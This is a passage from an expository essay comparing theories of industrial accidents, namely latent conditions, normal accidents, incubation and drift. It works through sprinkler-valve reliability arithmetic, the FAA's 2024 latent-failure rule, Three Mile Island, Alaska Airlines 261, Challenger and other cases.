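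The theories don't specify how often triggers occur or how long flaws stay dormant before meeting one. At least for simple equipment, both can be determined by counting.

### The arithmetic of a shut valve

Suppose that somebody leaves the warehouse's main valve shut about once in ten years, so that the fault rate, λ, is 0.1 a year. The company tests the valve once a year, which makes the test interval, T, one year. Just after a test, the valve is open. The chance that it is shut then rises steadily, reaching about λT, or 0.1, just before the next test. The average over the year is half of this:

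λT/2 = (0.1 × 1)/2 = 0.05

Engineers call this figure the average unavailability. (The exact value is 0.048, but the simple formula is close enough when λT is small.) If a fire that needs the sprinklers breaks out once every five years, the company should expect 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 unprotected fires a year, or one a century. Monthly tests reduce the unavailability to about 0.004 and unprotected fires to about 0.0008 a year, or one in 1,200 years.

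Since the two figures are multiplied, testing twelve times as often would reduce unprotected fires as much as preventing eleven fires out of twelve, and doing eleven more valve tests a year would be far easier. This seems a better argument for looking for latent conditions than Reason's, though it applies only to flaws that a test can find.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many flaws never meet a trigger. If a valve stays shut for eight months, there is about a one in eight chance of a fire in that time. So for every warehouse that burns down after such a lapse, about seven others have the same lapse and no fire. Investigators will examine the warehouse that burned down, but they will probably never hear about the other seven.

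One of the calculation's generous assumptions is that a test never causes the fault. In the original story, a contractor servicing the sprinklers left the valve shut. If one test in a thousand leaves the valve shut until the next test, this adds about 0.001 to the unavailability, however often the company tests. With weekly tests, this mistake would account for about half of the total.

Another assumption is that fires are no more likely when the valve is shut, but builders might shut off the water to move pipes and then start welding, which could cause a fire. The rates also have to stay the same, whereas Cook thought the mix of hidden failures in a complex system changes constantly as people change the technology, reorganise the work and try to remove the failures.

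### Two valves and shared faults

Suppose the company installs a second supply pipe with its own valve, so that the sprinklers have water if either valve is open. Each valve has an average unavailability of 0.05. If the company tests both valves on the same day, both are shut for more than 0.0025 of the time, which is the product of the two averages.

The reason is that both valves are most likely to be shut at the same time of year. Just after the tests, neither is shut. Six months later, each has a 0.05 chance of being shut, and the chance that both are shut is 0.0025. On the last day before the next tests, each has a 0.1 chance, and the chance for both is 0.01. The late months raise the average more than the early months lower it. At time t after the tests, the chance that both are shut is about (λt)², and averaging this over the whole interval gives

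λ²T²/3 = 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0033

The company could lower the average to about 0.0021 without doing more tests by testing one valve in January and the other in July, because the valves' chances of having failed would no longer peak at the same time.

Shared faults matter much more than the timing of tests. Suppose that 10% of each valve's faults affect both valves, perhaps because one contractor shuts both for the same job. These common-cause failures happen at a rate of 0.01 a year and stay hidden for half a year on average, so they add 0.01/2 = 0.005. The remaining independent faults contribute about 0.0027, for a total of 0.0077.

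| Average unavailability of the water supply | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Two valves, no shared faults | 0.0033 | 0.00002 |
| Two valves, 10% of faults shared | 0.0077 | 0.0004 |

With yearly tests, the second valve makes the supply six or seven times more reliable, compared with 15 times if there were no shared faults. With more frequent tests, shared faults make up a still larger share of the total. Testing twelve times as often cuts the independent part by a factor of 144, because T is squared, but cuts the shared part only by a factor of twelve. With monthly tests, shared faults account for about 96% of the total. A company already testing monthly would gain more from using two contractors than from testing every week.

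### The 2024 aviation rule

Aircraft designers face the same problem with more at stake. US rules already required any failure that would prevent safe flight to be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at an average of about one in a billion per flight hour. When a hidden failure and a second failure together would cause a crash, the average risk is roughly the chance that the hidden failure is present multiplied by the hourly chance of the second one. If the second failure had a one in 100 million chance per hour, a design could in principle meet the target even if a tenth of flights took off with the hidden failure present, one failure away from disaster without the crew knowing.

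The FAA changed this on 26 September 2024, when its rule for new designs of large aircraft took effect. The rule defines a significant latent failure as one that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more specific failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures where practical, and otherwise minimise the time they can stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would still meet the usual safety targets with the latent failure already present.

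The rule is stricter when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

1. It would be impractical to add further protection. After the Lauda Air crash, for example, regulators required a third lock on the thrust reverser, so that an accident would need three failures.
2. Once a hidden failure is present, the chance that further failures will complete the catastrophe is no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
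3. The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than one in 1,000.

The one in a billion target still applies, so a design cannot reach both limits at once. If the hidden failure has a probability of one in 1,000, the probability of the second failure must be no more than about one in a million per hour.

In its draft, the FAA compared the one in 1,000 limit with λT, the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure could stay hidden, rather than with the average, λT/2. For a single warehouse valve tested yearly, λT is 0.1, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, the company would have to test the valve about twice a week.

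The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and its guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one contractor might shut two valves on the same visit, the two closures would count as a single failure.

These limits depend on people doing the inspections, so the rule makes the necessary inspections a formal condition of the aircraft's design approval. The FAA gives the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A part that controlled the aircraft's pitch had worn out from too little lubrication.

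The rule follows Reason's advice about latent failures and also limits the triggers. Accident figures are unlikely to show its benefit, because European regulators had adopted similar requirements in January 2020 and manufacturers were already following most of them. The FAA left physical jams of the flight controls out of the rule's probability calculations because estimating their probabilities was impractical, and it covers them with separate requirements.

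### Rare failures in software

A software bug is there from the day a programmer writes it, so the valve formula does not work for it. A test that misses the bug does not make the program safer for the next month. Chance determines when a situation arises that sets the bug off.

Suppose a program fails in one use out of a million. Its developers run 10,000 tests, choosing the inputs at random from those that real users send. The chance that every test passes is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%. After release, people use the program 100 million times and it fails about 100 times, even though nobody was careless and nothing in the program changed. For a 95% chance of seeing even one failure before release, the developers would have needed about three million tests.

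Passing 10,000 tests in a row is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. Developers of language models face the same problem when they try to forecast rare behaviour, because models are used far more often than they are tested.

A failure rate of one in a million also depends on how the program is used. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of inputs and situations a system encounters in use. Suppose a booking program fails whenever a passenger's name has more than 40 letters, and one passenger in a million has such a name. If an airline in another country buys the program, and one in a thousand of its passengers has a name that long, the failure rate there will be a thousand times higher. The old test result can't be used to estimate the new airline's failure rate, and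 repeating the same 10,000 tests wouldn't help, because they would all pass again. But 10,000 new tests using the names of the new airline's passengers would probably produce about ten failures.

Testers can also try very long names on purpose. This is much more efficient than random testing, but only for triggers that somebody thinks of. For a race condition like the one at Amazon Web Services, the inputs may be ordinary, so the profile has to include how busy the system is and which program is running slowly.

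An attacker changes the profile most. The rarity of a failure-causing input among ordinary users is little protection against someone looking for it, because they need to find it only once and can then send it as often as they like.

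## Three Mile Island explained by each theory

The accident at Three Mile Island, which prompted Perrow to start his book, involved several dormant flaws and several triggers, rather than one of each as in the warehouse, so all three theories can explain it.

The plant's second reactor had been in commercial service for three months. It had two circuits of water. In the first, pumps pushed water past the hot core, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. In the steam generators, this water heated the water in the second circuit, which boiled into steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, kept the pressure in the first circuit steady. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged how much water the first circuit held by the level in the pressuriser.

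### The morning of 28 March 1979

The presidential commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident in its 1979 report. Workers had spent much of the night trying to clear a blocked filter in the second circuit. Water probably leaked from the filter system into the air lines that controlled its valves. At 36 seconds past 4 am, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down two seconds later.

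The first circuit could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as it should have. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

Emergency pumps had started automatically to feed the steam generators, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator saw that they were running. He did not notice that a valve was shut on each of the two pipes leading from them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

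By then the relief valve should have closed, but it had stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started the emergency cooling pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first circuit. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators were afraid that the pressuriser would fill completely, which they called "going solid". Without a cushion of steam, the pressure could swing sharply and damage the system. About two and a half minutes later, they turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

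The pressuriser was filling because the circuit was losing water. The leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up towards it. The operators took the rising water level, which was a sign of the leak, as proof that the circuit had too much water.

Eight minutes into the accident, somebody found and opened the two shut valves on the emergency pipes. More than 100 alarms had gone off by then. Soon after 5 am, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators turned off two at 5.14 and the other two at 5.41, and the top of the core was soon uncovered. A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and at 6.22 the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line.

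The building around the reactor held, and little radiation escaped. In 1981 Perrow wrote that the core might have melted instead of merely being damaged. Engineers later found that about half of it had melted. A chapter from the National Academies put the cost of the clean-up at more than a billion dollars.

### The same facts three times

Turner's book came out the year before the accident, so the last column below is what he would presumably have said.

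| | Perrow | Reason | Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water to the steam generators stops | Ordinary fault | Local trigger | Precipitating event |
| Valves on the emergency pipes are shut | Ordinary fault | Latent condition | Breach of the rules that nobody noticed |
| Relief valve sticks open | Ordinary fault | Local trigger | Repeat of earlier discrepant events |
| Light shows the signal, not the valve's position | Indirect information, which adds to complexity | Latent condition | Poor correction after an earlier warning |
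| Operators cut the emergency cooling | Reasonable response to baffling signals | Active failure | Mistake that people elsewhere had warned about |

Perrow emphasises how little sense the signals made at the time. Pressure was falling in the core and rising in the pressuriser, and even an official of Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's builder, called the indicators' behaviour mysterious. When the pressure in the reactor spiked later that day, an operator attributed it to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because several instruments were faulty. At one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half late. One supervisor testified that the crew knew they were seeing something different, but each decision was "based on something we knew about".

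Babcock and Wilcox blamed one failed valve and operators who did not follow the correct procedures. Perrow replied that there had been many equipment failures and a major design error. He thought a faulty check valve in the filter system had probably started the accident, but called the particular trigger "relatively insignificant" compared with how the failures interacted.

The accident fits Perrow's idea of complexity better than his idea of tight coupling. He pointed out that this design's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other firms' designs. But the core stayed covered for more than an hour and a half, long enough for the operators to have saved it if they had understood what was wrong.

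Although the shut valves closely resemble the warehouse's sprinkler valve, they are a weaker example for Reason's theory than they first appear. Operators had closed them for a test two days earlier and apparently never reopened them. One operator told the commission that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, he would expect to find one or two in the wrong position. But the commission concluded that losing the emergency water for eight minutes had no significant effect on the outcome, except to add to the confusion. It also could not rule out that somebody had reopened the valves after the test and then closed them by mistake, perhaps during the accident, in which case they would not have been a latent condition.

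The light was a more important latent condition. The relief valve had stuck open once before at this reactor, when the operators had no easy way to tell its position. The owners then installed the light, which Perrow calls a "parsimonious" solution. The operators' training was another latent condition, because it had taught them to fear going solid and had not prepared them for a leak that made the pressuriser fill. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), a report on medical errors that relies heavily on Reason, notes that investigators traced the latent errors back two years.

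That takes the story back to 1977, where Turner would probably have begun.

### Davis-Besse and the unanswered memo

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor came from the same maker as Three Mile Island's. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. According to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, the first twenty minutes were virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. Then an operator, Mike Derivan, realised what was happening, and the crew stopped the leak before it damaged the core. The reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity.

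Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. As Perrow tells it, Kelley then wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment not to cut the cooling too early. Only one engineer replied, and he had misunderstood the memo. Bert Dunn, who was senior to Kelley, took up the matter and wrote in February 1978 that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

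The warning then went to the customer service department, whose manager, Karrasch, said he had passed it to two subordinates. Neither remembered seeing it. After months of silence, an engineer called Walters met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving Walters unsure which problem he meant. The company sent the warning to its customers only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

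The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, was thinking of buying a similar reactor. One of its engineers, Carlyle Michelson, had independently described how this kind of accident could happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, received his report in November 1977 and did not pass it on. Babcock and Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that the company had already considered these matters.

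In Turner's terms, the accepted belief was that a full pressuriser meant a full circuit. Davis-Besse was a discrepant event, and so was each failure of the relief valve. Perrow counts at least eleven such failures at other plants. Michelson was an outsider whose complaint made little impression. Going solid was a decoy, a real danger that distracted people from a worse one.

Llory (1999), in *L'accident de la centrale nucléaire de Three Mile Island*, also describes an incubation period before an accident. He thinks the system deteriorates too gradually to cause obvious alarm, and that the start of this process often goes unnoticed among minor events. But he denies that the accident is inevitable.

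### Was it a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that it was not. He says management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain it, as they do many other disasters. This would be awkward for Perrow, whose leading example was Three Mile Island. Hopkins adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well.

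Perrow had answered much of this twenty years earlier. The commission also thought communication had failed, and he called that diagnosis "the phlogiston of organizational problems", after the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain burning. In his view, everyone at Babcock and Wilcox had done what they were supposed to do. Karrasch's department had put the memo behind work the regulator was demanding, which seemed the wrong priority only after the accident. At the industry's rate of about 2,000 event reports a year, roughly 3,000 would have reached the NRC between the two accidents. An operator would have had to remember the right one and recognise that it applied.

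The memo had also stalled because some of the company's experts feared that leaving the cooling on would make the system go solid. Perrow reports that the new instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months after the accident, and the industry went back to something closer to the old ones. So the right advice was less obvious than it now looks.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Karrasch was simply careless, but it doesn't show that the warning stood out only in hindsight. Kelley and Dunn had already picked Davis-Besse out of 3,000 reports and explained why it was dangerous, so nobody else at Babcock and Wilcox had to find it. The disagreement among the experts was a reason to study the question and decide it, but nobody decided it.

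Downer, who defends Perrow, unintentionally gives Hopkins another argument. He says a particular normal accident is very unlikely to happen twice, and that Three Mile Island's exact combination of faults might never recur even if the plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years. He may be right about the full combination, including the tag hanging over the light. But the commission thought the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had realised it was open, or if they had left the emergency cooling on. The same three things had gone wrong at Davis-Besse eighteen months before, so the faults unique to Three Mile Island were mostly the least important ones.

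Downer also points out that engineers could design a near-perfect relief valve for ten million dollars but could not do the same for every part of the plant. That is true, but this valve already had a worse record than most parts, and sending the memo would have cost almost nothing.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the system. Nobody in the control room anticipated this accident, which fits Perrow's definition, but at least three engineers elsewhere in the industry had. Perrow observed that a nuclear plant is tightly coupled inside but only loosely coupled to the rest of its industry, so warnings from elsewhere may not arrive. He has a reasonable case if the system is only the plant, but Hopkins is right if it includes the reactor's builder and the regulator. Perrow later excluded Fukushima from his definition because its owner had ignored warnings, and Babcock and Wilcox's treatment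 of Dunn's memo seems to count against Three Mile Island in the same way.

### Evidence that could settle it

To judge Perrow's point about hindsight, it would help most to know how many other warnings like Dunn's were circulating at Babcock and Wilcox in 1978. The company could have investigated all of them if there were five, but five hundred would make Perrow's point much stronger. The 2,000 annual reports are the wrong comparison, because most did not come with an engineer predicting damage to the core and repeatedly asking for an answer. Investigators would have to search the files for warnings that were not followed by an accident, which they have little reason to do after an accident has happened.

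Perrow doubted that the memo would have helped, because operators had to decide about the cooling before they could know what kind of leak they had. Researchers could test this by simulating the same leak for crews who had read the memo and crews who had not. But training at the time did not simulate accidents with several failures. The closest thing to a test is Davis-Besse, where the crew worked out the problem without any memo. That accident was less dangerous because the reactor was at low power, but an equally quick crew at Three Mile Island would have stopped the leak more than an hour before the core was uncovered. Although this is only one crew, it suggests that the Three Mile Island accident was hard to understand but not incomprehensible.

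Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. His forecast does not help much, because a count of near accidents would not show how many of them were normal accidents in his sense.

### Advice for 27 March

If the plant's managers had asked Reason for advice the day before the accident, he would have sent them to look for weaknesses in the defences. An inspector might have found the two shut valves and opened them within minutes, but that would not have saved the core. The relief valve was a better target. It had been leaking for weeks, which kept the pipe beyond it hot. A plant procedure, according to the commission, required operators to close the second valve in the line if that pipe went above 130°F, but they had got used to high readings and left it open. If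 they had closed it, the relief valve could have stuck open the next morning without draining the circuit.

Turner would have advised the plant's managers to ask what people elsewhere knew that contradicted their own beliefs. A telephone call to Davis-Besse might have been enough, but the managers would have needed some reason to ask about the pressuriser rather than one of many other things. His advice would have been more useful to Babcock and Wilcox, which had the memo and could have warned all its customers at once.

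Perrow offered little to a manager with only one day to act. He thought better training and equipment would prevent other kinds of accident, but that the only sure way to prevent a normal accident was not to run the plant. His theory also supports a more practical change that takes longer to make. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that the plant would depend less on the relief valve. Until then, the reactor could keep running without the turbine, which was a commercial advantage because it reduced expensive downtime.

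## Accidents with no distinct trigger or no neglected warning

The accident at Three Mile Island had a definite beginning, more than a year after Bert Dunn's warning, but other accidents have a less definite beginning or no such warning. Several researchers think organisations drift into accidents through steps that each seem reasonable, so the last step explains little. Downer thinks some accidents happen because engineers had good reasons to believe something false, in which case nobody ignored a warning.

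### How a maintenance interval grew

The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which the FAA cited in its rule on hidden failures, is a good example of drift. A nut travelled along a large screw to tilt the aircraft's horizontal tail, and this nut wore out. Without enough grease, the screw grinds away the nut's thread. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the time between greasings grew from the manufacturer's original recommendation.

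| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

The airline also measured the wear on the thread less often. In 1985 it lengthened the interval between checks from 2,500 hours to 5,000, when the manufacturer recommended 3,600. By 1996 the interval was about 9,550 hours. The two changes made each other worse, because less grease made the thread wear faster and fewer checks let the wear go unnoticed for longer. The regulator accepted the longer intervals between checks, and Dekker says nobody broke a rule.

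At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. Staff measured it again, got a better result and put the aircraft back into service. The nut gave way on an ordinary flight in January 2000 because too little thread remained, with no apparent trigger beyond the wear from one more flight.

Some of the steps in the drift were large, although Dekker describes it as a series of small ones. Moving the wear check to every second major service doubled the interval in a single change, and the last change to the greasing interval lengthened it by almost 60%. The recovered screw also showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease, which would be an ordinary maintenance failure in addition to the drift.

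### Why organisations drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher with a background in control engineering, offered an explanation of such accidents in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push people away from bankruptcy, and people move away from hard work on their own. Both movements tend to bring them closer to the accident boundary.

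Within this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Pressure to save money and effort pushes these variations towards cheaper and easier ways of working. Staff notice at once if a job costs too much or takes too long, but they may see no effect when they weaken one of several defences. How close they are to an accident also depends on what other people have done to the other defences.

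Rasmussen applied this to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Different people at different times had made decisions about the ship's design, passenger numbers, timetable and berths, each trying to save money or time. None of them could see how their decisions combined. He concluded that an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can release such an accident, and that without that variation, another cause would very likely release it later.

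Turner had said much the same about the last error, but Rasmussen adds a reason to expect the danger to grow, so *Drifting into failure* (2014) uses drift to explain what happens during Turner's incubation period. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. Since the modellers built it from his theory, this shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real companies behave this way. The Alaska figures are better evidence because people recorded the intervals at the time. It would help to know whether other airlines with the same aircraft had extended their intervals as far.

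Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room, and safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

Drift can also happen without much pressure to save money. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he used it to explain how American fighter pilots shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each group had adapted the rules to suit its own work, which caused little trouble while the groups rarely depended on one another. When they suddenly had to depend on one another, each expected the others to be following the original rules. Unlike the crash of Flight 261, this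 accident had an obvious trigger, the meeting between the fighters and the helicopters.

### Challenger and the damaged seals

The best-known case of drift is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each of its two booster rockets was a stack of steel sections. At each joint, two O-rings kept the hot gas in, and putty protected the rings from the heat. The joint was supposed to tighten when the rocket fired, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

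The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out what they found instead, and what they did about it.

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened instead of closing | Thiokol did not expect significant problems |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
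| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed the first ring in four joints, and heat had affected a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at a rocket's nozzle, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had also eroded | NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

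Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, called this process the normalisation of deviance. People see an unexpected result, find a reason to accept it, and then come to expect such results. In *System Effects*, she explains why the signs of danger looked less alarming before the accident than after it. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, linked the damage of January 1985 to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By the end, damage was so frequent that it had become routine.

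Engineers also had reason to think they were dealing with the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports Vaughan's point that their repeated fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept coming back. But one precaution was making the damage worse. After assembling a joint, technicians blew air into it to check that the rings sealed. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure. This blew holes in the putty, which directed jets of hot gas at the rings during launch. As the test pressure for the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the test could do this, but they wanted to be sure of finding bad rings.

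Vaughan does not think managers concealed the problem. Everybody at NASA knew about it, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was, and the engineers kept concluding that it was safe to fly. She calls this structural secrecy. NASA also needed to keep to its schedule, partly to secure its funding from Congress. It stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous one that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She found the same pattern in the loss of *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*, when the problem was foam that broke off and struck the shuttle.

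Her account explains why sensible people kept launching, but it overstates the agreement at NASA and Thiokol. In 1977 Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". The commission found no reply to two further memos, sent in 1978 and 1979. In December 1982 NASA formally recognised that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, yet at a review in February 1985 its managers accepted the erosion partly because of "redundancy". That July Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his vice-president that a failure could cost lives. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, and told the commission that he had said so, but not to "the right people".

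*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, records the commission's view that the accident was predictable. That view fits a neglected warning, in Turner's sense, better than a danger that nobody could see.

### Was the cold a trigger?

When a booster fires, the metal parts of each joint move apart within a fraction of a second, and the rubber ring between them has to spring outwards to stay in contact. Cold rubber does this slowly. In Thiokol's tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the morning of *Challenger*'s last launch, the joints were at about 31°F.

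The night before, Thiokol's engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's manager for the boosters, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had found the temperature data inconclusive, because one of the worst leaks past a ring had come on one of the warmest launches. Managers had compared only the flights with damage to the joints between booster sections, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

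All four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure for these joints, which complicates the comparison. But the same pattern appears among just the 15 flights at the higher pressure. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the six with damage is about one in 90 (15/1,365). The managers had all the figures they needed for this simple calculation.

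The cold was therefore a trigger in the ordinary sense, a change in operating conditions that made a known weakness much more dangerous. The launch of January 1985 had been four degrees colder than any before it, and *Challenger*'s was 22 degrees colder still. Drift is supposed to happen in small steps, but this step was very large, and the engineers noticed it.

Unlike the warehouse fire, this trigger depended on a decision, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Drift helps explain why it didn't. Managers had learned over years to accept damage to the rings, and they had come to expect anyone who objected to a launch to prove that it was unsafe.

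Rasmussen's theory suggests that if NASA had waited, something else would have destroyed a shuttle later. The nozzle ring that never sealed in April 1985 had been at 75°F, so a ring could fail without being cold. But the nozzle joints had a more dependable second ring than the kind of joint that failed on *Challenger*, and in that kind, no ring recovered from a flight had lost more than the 0.053 inches lost in 1981. Thiokol was also redesigning that joint and had 43 ideas for it by August 1985. If NASA had launched only in warm weather, it might have finished the redesign in time, although Boisjoly and Ebeling both complained that the work was going slowly.

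### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Much of what went wrong before *Challenger* was a failure of control rather than equipment. The manager who imposed the launch constraint could also waive it, and senior NASA officials apparently did not know it existed. Five days before the launch, somebody mistakenly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

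Leveson, one of Reason's critics, has built a general theory based on control, called STAMP. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a controller, which may be a person, a computer program or a management team, that keeps a model of the state of some process. The controller acts on the process, receives feedback and updates the model. The system is safe as long as these actions keep it within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure in a tank. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because the model is wrong, the feedback is missing or late, or the controller makes a bad decision.

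Her main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction. They warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and the gas it produced raised the pressure. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. Because there were too few temperature sensors, the operators could not see hot spots forming. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

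The automatic system and the relief valves worked as designed, as the parts of the Mars Polar Lander had, so an inspector looking for broken equipment would have found nothing wrong.

At Moerdijk, the restart still triggered a latent condition. Tests had once shown that the pellets and the liquid did not react, but the pellets' composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson says that her theory extends the older assumptions about accidents without discarding them, which seems right. Her theory adds a better list of places to look for flaws, such as the information that operators do not receive. But it shares with Reason's model the weakness that an investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control.

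### What drift changes in the older theories

Dekker objects that the idea of latent conditions describes the result of drift but not how it builds up. This is fair, since Reason's model does not cover how fast a weakness grows. But in 1996 the greasing interval of 2,550 hours was a latent condition regardless of its history, and an inspector could have found it by comparing it with the original 300. Someone who compared it only with the previous figure of 1,600 might have seen little wrong. Reason's advice to look for weaknesses therefore still holds, provided that inspectors measure them against the original standard rather than the previous one.

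Dekker also argues that in very safe industries, normal work rather than incidents precedes accidents. Mechanics greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through panels barely large enough for one hand. They never reported this as a problem because they did it every time. If he is right, an organisation that relies on incident reports will miss the discrepant events that Turner thought so important. *Challenger* does not fit this pattern well, because NASA recorded almost every damaged ring.

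Perrow's theory is largely unaffected, because pressure to save money and effort can wear away the defences of a simple system as well as a complex one. He had already excluded *Challenger* from his theory as a case of large, avoidable mistakes. Drift helps explain how such mistakes can seem small to the people making them.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot length of its fuselage tore away, leaving the first-class passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots managed to land. Clarabelle Lansing, a flight attendant who had disappeared through the hole, was the only person who died.

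Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to prevent this. Downer explains that metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. For added safety, the design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, because Boeing thought a broken engine blade would cause the worst damage.

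Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes as an aircraft aged. They were not very worried, because they believed no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. They had not considered that many small cracks might join. If the rivets in a row are an inch apart and each hole has a crack running towards the next, each crack has to grow by less than an inch for the whole row to open like perforated paper. Forty such gaps make a 40-inch crack. Something like this happened on Flight 243, and the straps could not stop it.

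In tests, Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many as it expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks. It also drove 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. Aloha's aircraft dated from 1969 and made many short flights in warm, salty air. Faulty glue let salt water in between its metal sheets. The water corroded the metal, forced the sheets apart and strained the rivets.

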